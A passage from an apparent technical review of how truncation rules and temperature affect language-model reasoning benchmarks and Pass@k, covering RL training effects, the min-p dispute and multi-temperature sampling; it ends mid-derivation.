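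Yue and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning added no new reasoning. For two AIME problems, they measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, and found that they were among the responses the base model was most likely to write. Two problems are weak evidence for such a general claim. A small model trained on a stronger reasoning model's traces had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, so further training doesn't always narrow what a model can solve.

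### Newer results on whether training adds anything

Later work mostly finds that training enables models to solve some new problems but makes them lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems across epochs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some problems that the initial model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of losses offset these gains. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems.

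The same paper sorted problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded and trained separate models on single groups. Training only on problems with no successes raised Pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems the model already solved more often could lower it. (The eight attempts were presumably made before training, since GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt at it fails.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also found that the choice of problems matters. Ordinary training gave limited gains at Pass@256 and sometimes losses, whereas a curriculum built around the limits of what the model could solve improved it more consistently.

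*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by the base model's performance and argues that the losses are concentrated where correct traces exist but are rare. On these problems, the model may commit to a wrong approach before it has seen the right one succeed, much as in the three-token example. Training can do little damage on problems that the base model never solves.

The largest experiment, *Ring-Zero* (2026), trained a trillion-parameter model directly from its base version and found no decline in Pass@1024 during early training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while Pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets this as an early phase of discovering reasoning patterns and a later phase of using them more reliably.

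These results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest, because "unsolvable" here means no success in a few hundred attempts. If training raises a problem's success rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the problem will probably count as newly solvable, even though the base model could already solve it. Likewise, a problem that counts as lost may still be solvable, with successes ten times rarer than before. I would put more weight on the overall pattern than on which problems are labeled solvable. Training makes success more reliable on many problems, and whether the total number solved at large k goes up or down depends on the choice of problems and the length of training.

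### Sampling from one distribution and updating another

Truncation can also act during training, when the software generates the attempts that the model learns from. If it generates them with top-p but computes the update from the model's full distribution, the two distributions no longer match, because top-p gives zero probability to some tokens that have positive probability under the policy being updated.

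Under plain sampling, adding the same constant c to every advantage makes no difference on average, because the pushes on each logit cancel out. Wang and colleagues show that under truncation they don't cancel. The expected change in the logit of token i is

η × c × (q_i − p_i)

where q_i is the token's probability after truncation and p_i is its probability before. In the seven-token example from earlier, top-p at 0.9 kept A, B and C. With a positive c, their logits rise in proportion to 0.061, 0.020 and 0.009, and D's falls in proportion to 0.05, whether or not D leads to good solutions. With a negative c, all the signs flip and training pushes up the tail, noise included.

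GRPO's advantages average to zero over the attempts in a group, but such a constant can still arise from differences in length. Many recipes weight every token equally, so longer attempts carry more weight. If long attempts fail more often, the average advantage per token is negative. Some recipes leave attempts that hit the length limit out of the update but still count them as failures in the group average, which can make the average advantage per token positive.

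Training with truncated sampling can narrow a model's distribution or broaden it until accuracy collapses, depending on how overlong attempts are treated. Both outcomes occurred in training runs of a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. When overlong attempts counted as failures, entropy rose sharply and accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to zero within 50 steps. When the update left them out, entropy fell from 0.30 to 0.07 over 100 steps. In shorter runs without truncation, the two ways of treating overlong attempts gave almost the same entropy.

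Importance weighting, a standard correction for mismatched distributions, multiplies each token's update by p_i / q_i. Here that ratio equals, for every kept token, the total probability that the rule kept, which averaged 0.99. The correction therefore shrinks the drift by about 1% and leaves the rest, because no weighting can make up for tokens that the sampler never draws.

Two other fixes work. One is to switch truncation off while generating attempts, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) does by setting temperature and top-p to 1.0 and disabling top-k. The other is to truncate both distributions in the same way. In the method *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls Keep Sampling Mask, the system records which tokens truncation removed at each step, then removes the same tokens from the updated model's distribution before computing the update. DeepSeek-AI wanted to keep truncation because it stops extremely unlikely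 tokens from becoming training targets. It also reports, without giving figures, that top-p with the mask helped the model stick to one language.

Wang and colleagues tested a close equivalent on a 9-billion-parameter model. After ten steps, accuracy was 75.3% with uncorrected truncation, 84.2% with matching truncation and 84.0% without truncation. All three runs continued from a model that had already undergone 20 steps of uncorrected training, so some of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage.

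In a survey of 105 reports and recipes, 55 disclosed how they sampled during training. Of those, 46 used no truncation and a matching temperature, two truncated with a correction, and seven had an uncorrected mismatch in truncation or temperature. Most reports on large models were among the 50 that did not disclose their sampling, so an evaluator often can't tell which of these groups a model belongs to.

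When the training update applies the same truncation mask that was used in sampling, the update at a given step does not directly raise or lower the logits of the removed tokens. Those logits change only through the weights that all steps share. This can matter at test time, because an evaluator who switches to plain sampling also draws from a tail that training has never directly corrected.

### Adaptive truncation during training

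*Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (Dia, 2026) makes the strongest case for truncating during training. Its method, ANTS, builds on top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest. At each step, ANTS sets n to γ times the entropy of the distribution, within fixed limits, so it truncates much more strictly when the model is confident than when it is uncertain. With γ = 5 and a logit standard deviation of 2.2, ANTS removes every token with less than about a third of the top token's probability when the entropy is 0.1, if the limits on n allow it. When the entropy is 1.5, it keeps even a token that is ten million times less likely than the top one.

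For each attempt, a controller picks one of ten values of γ between 5 and 32, or a fallback with no truncation. It learns from the entropy of the distributions these settings produce, not from whether the answers are correct. Since cutting the tail never raises entropy, this reward favours looser settings, and the fallback most of all. Dia reports that training without the fallback often began well and later became unstable.

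The experiments compared training with ANTS against training without logit truncation, using a model with 33 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active per token. The table gives the difference at three limits on output length, in points or, for the programming contest site Codeforces, in Elo rating.

| Benchmark | 8K tokens | 16K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +4.2 | +2.2 | +3.1 |
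| AIME 2025 | +3.7 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.0 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| IFBench, strict (following instructions) | +1.9 | +7.6 | +10.8 |
| Codeforces, Elo | −59 | +230 | +212 |
| Reported mean of percentage benchmarks | +1.9 | +3.8 | +5.2 |

The reported means are higher than the plain averages of the paper's eight percentage rows, which are about 1.5, 3.1 and 4.5 points. Two of those rows are strict and loose scores on the same IFBench test. Without them, the averages are 1.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points, so the gain still grows with length, but much less steeply.

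These are average scores of separately trained models over a series of training checkpoints, not Pass@k, so they can't show whether ANTS widened or narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. Dia doesn't say whether the update used the same mask as the sampler. If it didn't, the mismatch that Wang and colleagues describe could have raised or lowered the scores.

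## What experiments show when truncation is switched on or off

The most direct way to measure the effect of truncation is to run a trained model on the same problems with and without it, changing nothing else. Few published comparisons do this. Most come from papers that propose a new decoding method and include plain and truncated sampling as baselines. Most also score single attempts, so a loss of rare solutions would barely affect the results.

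### Thirteen models at ordinary temperatures

La Rosa ran the most careful comparison of single attempts, testing thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. Almost all of the 232,700 graded answers were to the same 50 problems from GSM8K and 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test. All thirteen models ran with plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Ten of them also ran with top-p at 0.95, top-k at 40, min-p at 0.05 and top-nσ at 1. The software, prompts and grading were the same throughout.

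Under plain sampling, six models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. La Rosa calls these models fragile. Llama-3.1-8B did worst, falling from 48% to 10%, and the others were Hermes-3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, OLMo-3-7B and two more Llama models. The other seven, the robust group, lost at most 10 points. Hermes-3 started from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B but lost half as much (19 points), so the later stages of training affect how much a model's score falls at high temperature.

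Among the fragile models, the share of attempts that hit the token limit or ended without a readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share that finished with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. One Llama attempt starts by explaining how to value inventory from gross profit and ends in a string of unrelated words, including "sediment", "conduit" and "France". La Rosa had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, label 152 outputs without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. It judged all eight of the cut-off Llama-3.1 answers from temperature 1.3 to be degenerate, and all eight from 0.7 to be coherent reasoning that hit the token limit.

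For Pass@k, this kind of failure mainly wastes attempts. At temperature 1.3, only about one in eight Llama-3.1 attempts on MMLU-Pro ended with an answer in the requested form. If the other seven had failed regardless of the question, an evaluator would need about eight times as many attempts to reach the same Pass@k on a hard problem. This is a practical limit that more attempts could overcome. Hard questions would probably need an even larger increase, because the answers in the requested form came disproportionately from easy questions. Always taking the top token scored 78.9% on the questions with such answers, but about 54% on the full set.

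On the robust models, truncation made almost no difference at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. La Rosa made 96 comparisons with plain sampling (six models, four rules, two tests and two temperatures), and the largest gain was 3.3 points. The 95% upper bound on the largest true gain is 9.0 points, so a useful improvement somewhere is still possible. Only one of the 96 confidence intervals is entirely above zero, and three are entirely below it (top-p on Mistral-7B, and top-k on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B). Chance alone would produce about five intervals that exclude zero, so these four are weak evidence of a real effect.

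Each score is based on only 50 questions, so the results are quite noisy. La Rosa concludes that all of the thirteen models except Llama-3.1-8B kept their accuracy at temperature 1.0. But in the first round of tests, Hermes-3's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 46.7% at temperature 0.7 to 36.0% at 1.0. When La Rosa ran it again to compare samplers, it scored 42.7% at both temperatures.

At temperature 1.3, every truncation rule helped every fragile model La Rosa tested it on. Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four levels of numerical precision, scored 7.0% on MMLU-Pro with plain sampling, 16.0% with top-p, 26.8% with top-k, 39.5% with min-p and 48.8% with top-nσ. Top-p recovered the least, as expected, because it truncates less at high temperatures. But the same model scored 47.8% with plain sampling at temperature 0.7, so lowering the temperature would have recovered nearly as much as the best truncation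 rule did.

The robust models also broke down at higher temperatures. With plain sampling at a temperature of 1.5, Qwen2.5-7B lost 24 points on GSM8K and Gemma-3-12B lost 15. At 2.0, each lost more than 80. All three models tested at these temperatures broke down at lower temperatures on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K. Typical answers on MMLU-Pro are about twice as long, so this is as expected if each extra token adds another chance of error.

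La Rosa's results may not hold for reasoning models, which write far longer traces than any in the main experiments. Those experiments allowed 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro, and ran the Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. In a small check with thinking on, using 25 questions from each test, Qwen3-8B dropped 10 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and lost nothing on GSM8K. With thinking off, it dropped 2.7 points on the full 50 MMLU-Pro questions. La Rosa therefore doesn't extend the results to thinking mode, or to drawing many samples and keeping the best.

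### Comparisons with more than one attempt

Two papers report Pass@k for both plain and truncated sampling, each as baselines for a new method. Li and colleagues tested their tree search on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems introduced with Codex, with up to eight attempts per problem. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that steers attempts away from each other on mathematics, science and programming problems, with up to 64 attempts per problem.

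The table puts their baselines beside the single-attempt results. The MMLU-Pro rows come from La Rosa, the HumanEval rows from Li and colleagues, the AIME rows from Zeng and colleagues, and the GSM8K and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) rows from the paper that introduced min-p. The MBPP row repeats a result from *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, whose majority-vote scores were also higher with truncation on small models. Settings differ between studies, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The HumanEval runs combined top-p with top-k at 10. Some of the temperatures listed as 1.0 for HumanEval and AIME are inferred from the plain baseline.

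| Model | Test | T | Attempts, k | Plain | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 0.7 | 1 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 1.0 | 1 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 1.5 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| Mistral Large | GPQA | 0.5 | 1 | 37.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| Mistral Large | GPQA | 1.0 | 1 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 34.6 |
| Mistral Large | GPQA | 2.0 | 1 | 20.1 | 21.2 | 27.5 |
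| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 0.7 | 1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 1.0 | 1 | 39.7 | 46.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 1.3 | 1 | 7.0 | 16.0 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HumanEval | 1.0 | 2 | 25.0 | 31.7 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HumanEval | 1.0 | 8 | 47.0 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 1.0 | 2 | 46.3 | 49.4 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 1.0 | 8 | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.8 |
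| Qwen2.5-0.5B | HumanEval | 1.0 | 2 | 18.3 | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | HumanEval | 1.0 | 8 | 33.5 | 45.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MBPP | 1.0 | 32 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 1.0 | 1 | 61.3 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 1.3 | 1 | 57.7 | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 1.0 | 2 | 64.0 | 68.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 1.0 | 8 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 83.4 |
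| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | 1.0 | 1 | 6.6 | – | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | 1.0 | 16 | 30.3 | – | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HumanEval | 1.0 | 2 | 67.7 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HumanEval | 1.0 | 8 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | MMLU-Pro | 1.0 | 1 | 59.0 | 61.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | AIME 2024 | 1.0 | 1 | 38.1 | – | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | AIME 2024 | 1.0 | 64 | 70.0 | – | 76.7 |
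| Qwen3.5-9B | MMLU-Pro | 1.0 | 1 | 58.7 | 60.7 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MMLU-Pro | 1.3 | 1 | 38.0 | 53.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 1.0 | 1 | 57.2 | – | 58.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2025 | 1.0 | 1 | 49.0 | – | 53.8 |

For the smallest models, truncation helped a lot at every number of attempts tested. On HumanEval, min-p raised the half-billion-parameter Qwen model's Pass@8 from 33.5% to 46.3%. But when Li and colleagues used plain sampling at a temperature of 0.6, the same model reached 48.2%, higher than with any truncated baseline. Its lead was clearer at four attempts, where it scored 42.1% against 39.6% for the best truncated baseline. The small model therefore benefits when tail tokens become rarer, but there is no evidence here that it benefits from excluding them entirely.

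If truncation removed rare solutions, one would expect min-p to lead plain sampling at few attempts and trail it at many. The larger Qwen2.5 models come closest to this pattern. With the 14-billion-parameter model, min-p led by 8.5 points at two attempts and by 3.0 at four, then trailed by 3.0 at eight. With the 7-billion-parameter model, min-p also went from leading to trailing on HumanEval, and on AIME 2025 it went from 1.7 points ahead at one attempt to 0.8 behind at sixteen.

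I would not read much into these crossings. The largest is five problems out of 164, and nearly all of the HumanEval scores correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests that the researchers drew k attempts and counted successes instead of using the less noisy estimator. If the two samplers disagreed on fifteen problems, plain sampling would get a five-problem lead by solving ten of them, and chance alone would give it at least ten about 15% of the time. On AIME 2025, 0.8 points is about a quarter of one problem. Top-p combined with top-k also removes tokens, but it stayed slightly ahead of plain sampling at eight attempts on both larger models.

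Results for Qwen3-8B suggest the opposite, and at a larger k. On AIME 2024, its Pass@64 was 70.0% with plain sampling, averaged over three runs, and between 73.3% and 76.7% with min-p, depending on the threshold. A threshold of 0.3, three times the common setting, gave 76.7%. That is two more problems out of 30 than plain sampling solved, while the plain runs varied by about one problem. If the tail held many solutions that this model needed, such a severe cut should have noticeably lowered Pass@64.

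Zeng and colleagues write that plain sampling often overtakes methods designed for diversity as k grows. This fits the idea that truncation lowers the best performance a model can reach, but the observation also covers other methods, including one that raises the temperature for only the first token and another that penalises tokens from earlier outputs.

Zeng and colleagues ran only one model as a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. On single attempts, min-p never did worse than plain sampling, and its lead ranged from zero on GPQA to 4.8 points on AIME 2025. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the lead was 2.0 points with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.3 points with a limit of 16,384. Perhaps truncation kept some traces short enough to finish under the lower limit, in which case a higher limit would remove part of its benefit. Differences this small could also be due to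 chance.

### The dispute over min-p

The most public dispute over whether truncation rules perform differently concerns min-p. Nguyen and colleagues reported that it beat other samplers on reasoning benchmarks and creative writing, and that human readers preferred its output. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and earned a talk there.

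*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) is the main rebuttal. According to Schaeffer's (2025) blog post of the same name, it began when a Stanford doctoral student who admired min-p spent three months trying to improve on it. The student came away feeling that all samplers were roughly the same and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

Schaeffer and colleagues first reanalyzed the human ratings. The original analysis had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. It had also pooled every condition into a single test, including one with top-p set to 0.1, a setting so strict that readers rated its stories about 2 out of 10 for diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues left that condition out and compared min-p separately with plain sampling and with top-p, for quality and diversity at each of three temperatures. Min-p was significantly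 better in five of the twelve comparisons. After a correction for running twelve tests, it was significantly better only in quality against plain sampling at a temperature of 3.

The critics next ran a large sweep on GSM8K, testing nine models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. To keep the comparison fair, they picked the same number of settings at random for each sampler, recorded its best score, and repeated this 150 times. Min-p's best scores were about the same as those of the other samplers. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts were in a format meant only for Llama models. With the standard format, min-p came out ahead on 2 of 12 models.

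Unequal tuning also affected the creative-writing results, where another language model judged the stories. Min-p was tried with about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling. The original paper reported the higher of two min-p scores (52.0 rather than 50.1) and the lower of two top-p scores (50.1 rather than 50.4). A claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p was based on a text search full of false matches, and Nguyen and colleagues withdrew it.

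Nguyen and colleagues reply mostly in their revised paper. They restored the missing ratings and ran a second human study, which they say supports the original finding. The critics disagree, because min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did at a milder setting. On the benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing samplers at a fixed temperature, since users commonly pick a temperature first. They also cite outside replications of min-p's advantage at medium to high temperatures, including one by the developers of top-nσ.

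Much of the benchmark evidence is compatible with both positions. At a fixed high temperature, min-p usually does better, and the critics concede that it sometimes helps there. When each sampler is run at its own best temperature, the advantage mostly disappears. There are signs of this in the original tables, where Mistral Large's best GPQA score was 40.2%, with top-p at a temperature of 0.5. Min-p lost much less accuracy than top-p as the temperature rose to 3, but at that temperature it scored 22.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options.

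One result from Nguyen and colleagues does conflict with La Rosa's. They found that either top-p or min-p raised Mistral-7B's GSM8K score by more than five points at a temperature of 0.7, several times the standard error. La Rosa found no gain from either method on a Mistral-7B model at that temperature, and a loss with top-p. The two studies used different prompts and software, and possibly different versions of the model. Between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, accuracy with plain sampling fell from 29.6% to 17.5% in Nguyen's study but barely changed in La Rosa's, so a temperature of 0.7 may already have been high enough to reduce accuracy in Nguyen's setup.

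Neither side measured Pass@k. Nguyen and colleagues found that min-p offered the better trade-off between accuracy and the variety of correct answers, but they measured accuracy by majority vote. Whether min-p raises Pass@k, which might be its most important use for an evaluator, therefore remains open. If a model tries approaches at a temperature of 1.5 that it rarely tries at 0.7, a rule that keeps the text readable at 1.5 could raise Pass@k at large k even though it doesn't improve the best single-attempt score.

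### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only truncation in a current reasoning model with hundreds of attempts per problem, though that experiment would not be hard to run. Zeng and colleagues compared min-p with plain sampling on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, but stopped at 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues went up to 1,024 attempts but used top-p for every model.

The experiment would use one open reasoning model, with thinking on, and about 100 hard problems. The model would attempt each problem 1,024 times in each of four conditions: plain sampling and the developer's recommended truncation, each at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. Plain sampling at 0.6 makes tail tokens rarer without forbidding them. If it solved as many problems as truncation with few attempts per problem, and more with many, the damage from truncation would come from forbidding tokens, and an evaluator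 could avoid the noise by lowering the temperature instead of truncating. All other sampling rules would have to be explicitly turned off, and temperature and truncation would have to be applied in the same order throughout.

The popular AIME problems would be a poor choice for comparing plain and truncated sampling. Their answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. When the reasoning fails, plain sampling may well produce a wider range of answers than truncated sampling, and would then be right by luck more often. Tasks that require formal proofs or programs checked by thorough tests would avoid this problem.

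The choice of problems could also bias the result. An evaluator might run a pilot with truncation on, keep the problems the model seldom solves, and then compare sampling with and without truncation on those problems. This is fine as long as the final scores exclude the pilot attempts. If they include them, the score with truncation will be biased downward, because the problems were selected for the model's failures in those attempts.

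The informative result would be a problem that plain sampling solves repeatedly and truncated sampling never solves. Suppose the two samplers are equally good at a problem and, with the same number of attempts each, produce 11 successes in total. The chance that all 11 come from plain sampling is 1 in 2,048. With 100 problems, the chance of even one such false alarm is therefore less than 5% for a given pair of conditions. Plain sampling needs a success rate of about 1% to produce 11 successes in 1,024 attempts. For problems it solves once in a thousand attempts, the same test would take about 11,000 attempts per condition.

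The evaluator would have to generate the attempts with truncation separately. Filtering the samples drawn without truncation would leave almost nothing, because nearly every long trace contains a token that truncation would have excluded.

Tan and colleagues measured an average of about 12,300 tokens per attempt for a small Qwen3 reasoning model. At that length, running the four conditions would take about five billion tokens. Zeng and colleagues generated around 4,600 tokens a second with Qwen3-8B on a single consumer graphics card, running 512 attempts at once. At that speed, the experiment would take about 300 hours. Long traces need more memory, which would slow generation, but even at a tenth of the speed the experiment would take 3,000 hours. Schaeffer and colleagues used twice as many GPU-hours, on faster GPUs, for their single-attempt sweeps.

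La Rosa's work suggests also measuring the share of attempts in each condition that reach the token limit or never give an answer, which requires no answer key. If plain sampling at temperature 1.0 scored lower than truncated sampling but a third of its attempts had become incoherent, the comparison would be weak evidence about the value of low-probability tokens. If both conditions finished nearly all their attempts and no problem showed an 11-to-0 split, truncation would probably not be hiding many problems that the model can solve in 1% or more of its attempts.

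## Spreading attempts over several temperatures

The simplest alternative to truncation is to vary the temperature instead, which makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common without ruling any out. Suppose that at T = 1 the top token has probability 0.9 and a useful alternative has 0.001, a ratio of 900 to 1. The ratio grows to about 84,000 to 1 at T = 0.6 and shrinks to about 290 to 1 at T = 1.2.

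Temperature affects every step, so raising it to make a rare idea more likely at one step also makes a wrong digit more likely in every calculation. At high settings the text becomes incoherent, and some heavily trained reasoning models gain nothing even from a moderate increase. The best temperature probably differs from problem to problem, and the evaluator doesn't know it in advance, so one option is to divide the attempts among several temperatures.

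### Twelve temperatures and five benchmarks

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe tested sampling at several temperatures on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They generated 1,024 attempts per problem at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, plus a single attempt at 0. Pooling the attempts from all temperatures raised the share of problems solved at least once by 7.3 percentage points over 1,024 attempts at T = 0.6, averaged over the four models and five benchmarks.

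The table converts their percentages into extra problems solved.

| Benchmark (problems) | 8B | 4B | 1.7B | 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| MATH500, hardest level (134) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench (175) | 13 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Hi-ToM (200) | 5 | 18 | 36 | 22 |

A gain of 6.7 points on AIME means two more problems solved. The largest average gain is on Hi-ToM, which tests whether a model can track what each character in a story believes. It is 10.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the other four benchmarks. This gain is also the least reliable, because the smallest model solved 71.5% of Hi-ToM at T = 0.6 while the next-smallest solved only 37.0%, and Wu and colleagues say that weak models sometimes solve these problems for spurious reasons.

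They also compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of it trained with further reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025 with thinking mode on. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B did not quite catch up with Polaris within 128 attempts. With attempts pooled over temperatures up to 1.4, it solved 27 of the 30 problems, as many as Polaris did, but the two models did not solve exactly the same problems.

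### Two successes in 1,024

The pooled runs in the headline comparison covered several temperatures, but they also had twelve times as many attempts as the baseline. If a model solves a problem on average once in 5,000 attempts at every temperature, a run of 1,024 attempts will find a solution about 18% of the time, and twelve such runs together will find one about 91% of the time. That gain comes entirely from the extra attempts, but it could be mistaken for an effect of varying the temperature.

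Wu and colleagues argue that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures. Their case study is an AIME 2025 problem about counting the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)). The correct approach is to reduce the equation to sin(5x) = k/7 for whole numbers k from −7 to 7, then count the solutions for each k. Qwen3-4B did this in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 but never at T = 0.9, where it typically guessed the number of zeros from a list of approximate crossing points.

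This is weak evidence of a difference. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts at T = 0.9 would fail about 13% of the time. If all twelve temperatures had that rate, we would expect one or two of them to show no successes. Nearly every attempt at T = 0.7 failed too, so a typical failure at T = 0.9 does little to explain why no attempt succeeded there.

Wu and colleagues' better evidence is a control at a single temperature. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, they increased the attempts at T = 0.7 from 1,024 to 13,312, slightly more than the pooled runs had in total. The extra attempts produced some new correct answers. They then used GPT-5 to compare the reasoning with human-written solutions, as they did for any AIME problem with a success rate of about 3% or less, and it classified all the new answers as lucky guesses. (Uniformly random guesses would be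 right about 13 times in 13,312.) The extra attempts therefore solved no additional problems, while pooling temperatures solved two.

A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,024 at T = 0.7 would average 13 successes in a run that long and would have about a two-in-a-million chance of producing none. The problems left unsolved probably have success rates below about 1 in 4,400 at that temperature. So the simplest noise explanation, that the other temperatures just had more draws, doesn't account for the two extra problems.

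These problems are more convincing the more often the model solved them at the other temperatures, where it made about 11,300 attempts in total. If the success rate were the same at every temperature, a problem's only success would fall among the other temperatures 46% of the time, while five successes would all fall there only 2% of the time. The control also can't settle the case of the sine function, which the model solved at T = 0.7, because that would take a long run at T = 0.9.

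I think the control makes a real temperature effect more likely than not for this model, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. At a matched budget, the advantage was two problems out of 30, half the four-problem advantage in the table. The other results in the table have no such control.

### Whether the plateau came from truncation

The plateau at 13,312 attempts would mean something different if truncation was on. Wu and colleagues report the temperatures and the number of attempts, but not top-p or top-k. They ran the models on vLLM, where leaving these settings unspecified doesn't guarantee untruncated sampling. According to vLLM's documentation, its server by default reads a configuration file supplied with the model, which can replace vLLM's sampling values with those the model's creator recommends. By contrast, in the version documented in the example script *Basic With Model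 Default Sampling*, users running vLLM directly from Python had to request the model's recommended settings.

If these runs used plain sampling, the solutions missing at the plateau are possible at T = 0.7 but too rare to find in 13,312 attempts. If they used truncation, those solutions could be impossible at T = 0.7, and higher temperatures might have helped by letting removed tokens back in. Tan and colleagues used top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 with their Qwen3 models. Suppose these runs used the same values, with temperature applied first, and a step has two plausible tokens. The less likely token survives truncation at T = 0.7 only if its probability at temperature 1 is above about 11%, while at T = 1.2 the threshold is about 3%. A solution that depends on a 5% token at such a step would then be impossible at T = 0.7 and fairly easy to reach at T = 1.2.

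Top-p truncation can't explain why the model solves a problem at T = 0.7 but not at 0.9, because raising the temperature never shrinks the set of tokens that top-p keeps. It could explain why some problems were solved only at higher temperatures. Repeating the long run with top-p at 1 and top-k explicitly off would test this. A check that takes less compute would be to see whether top-p at T = 0.7 would have removed any tokens in the correct traces from higher temperatures.

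### Voting to save attempts

Sampling at twelve temperatures takes about twelve times as much compute as sampling at one, so Wu and colleagues designed a voting method that stops early on easy problems. It excludes temperatures from 0.1 to 0.3, since higher ones could also produce the solutions found there. In each round, the method makes one new attempt at each remaining temperature. It stops work on a problem only when the same answer makes up at least 80% of the attempts at every temperature.

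The vote decides where to stop sampling and doesn't choose the final answer. On the mathematics and programming benchmarks, it lost none of the problems that full pooling had solved. It did worse on Hi-ToM, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 55.0% to 42.0%, presumably because samples at different temperatures often gave the same wrong answer.

The method cut computation by 27–46% on average, depending on the model. Dropping three of the twelve temperatures accounts for 25 percentage points of that, so voting saved almost no computation for the smallest model. On AIME, the largest model still needed about eight times as much computation as sampling at a single temperature. An evaluator with an answer key can skip the vote and stop at the first verified success, which leaves most of the budget for unsolved problems.

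### One temperature chosen for the number of attempts

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested the idea with far more data. They drew about 1,500 attempts per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2. They used four models (two from the Qwen3 family, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B) on programming, mathematics and Hi-ToM.

Nearly every question had a single best temperature, with the success rate falling on either side. At T = 0 the model always gives the same output, so the success rate is either 1 or 0. A rate that starts at 1 falls as the temperature rises, while one that starts at 0 climbs to a peak and then falls. Orly and colleagues also measured the range of temperatures that gave at least half the peak success rate for each question. Harder questions had narrower ranges that overlapped less, but the width and overlap shrank slowly,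 in proportion to the logarithm of the difficulty.

They then calculated the best way to divide k attempts among temperatures. It beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature separately for each k. Spreading attempts evenly, as Wu and colleagues did, did slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature.

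A case with two questions explains why. Suppose each question has its own best temperature, where an attempt succeeds with probability P_E, and almost no chance at the other's. A compromise temperature gives both questions a probability P_C. Splitting k attempts evenly leaves each question with k/2 useful ones, so for small probabilities the chances of failure are roughly

exp(−k × P_E / 2) for the split, and exp(−k × P_C) for the compromise.

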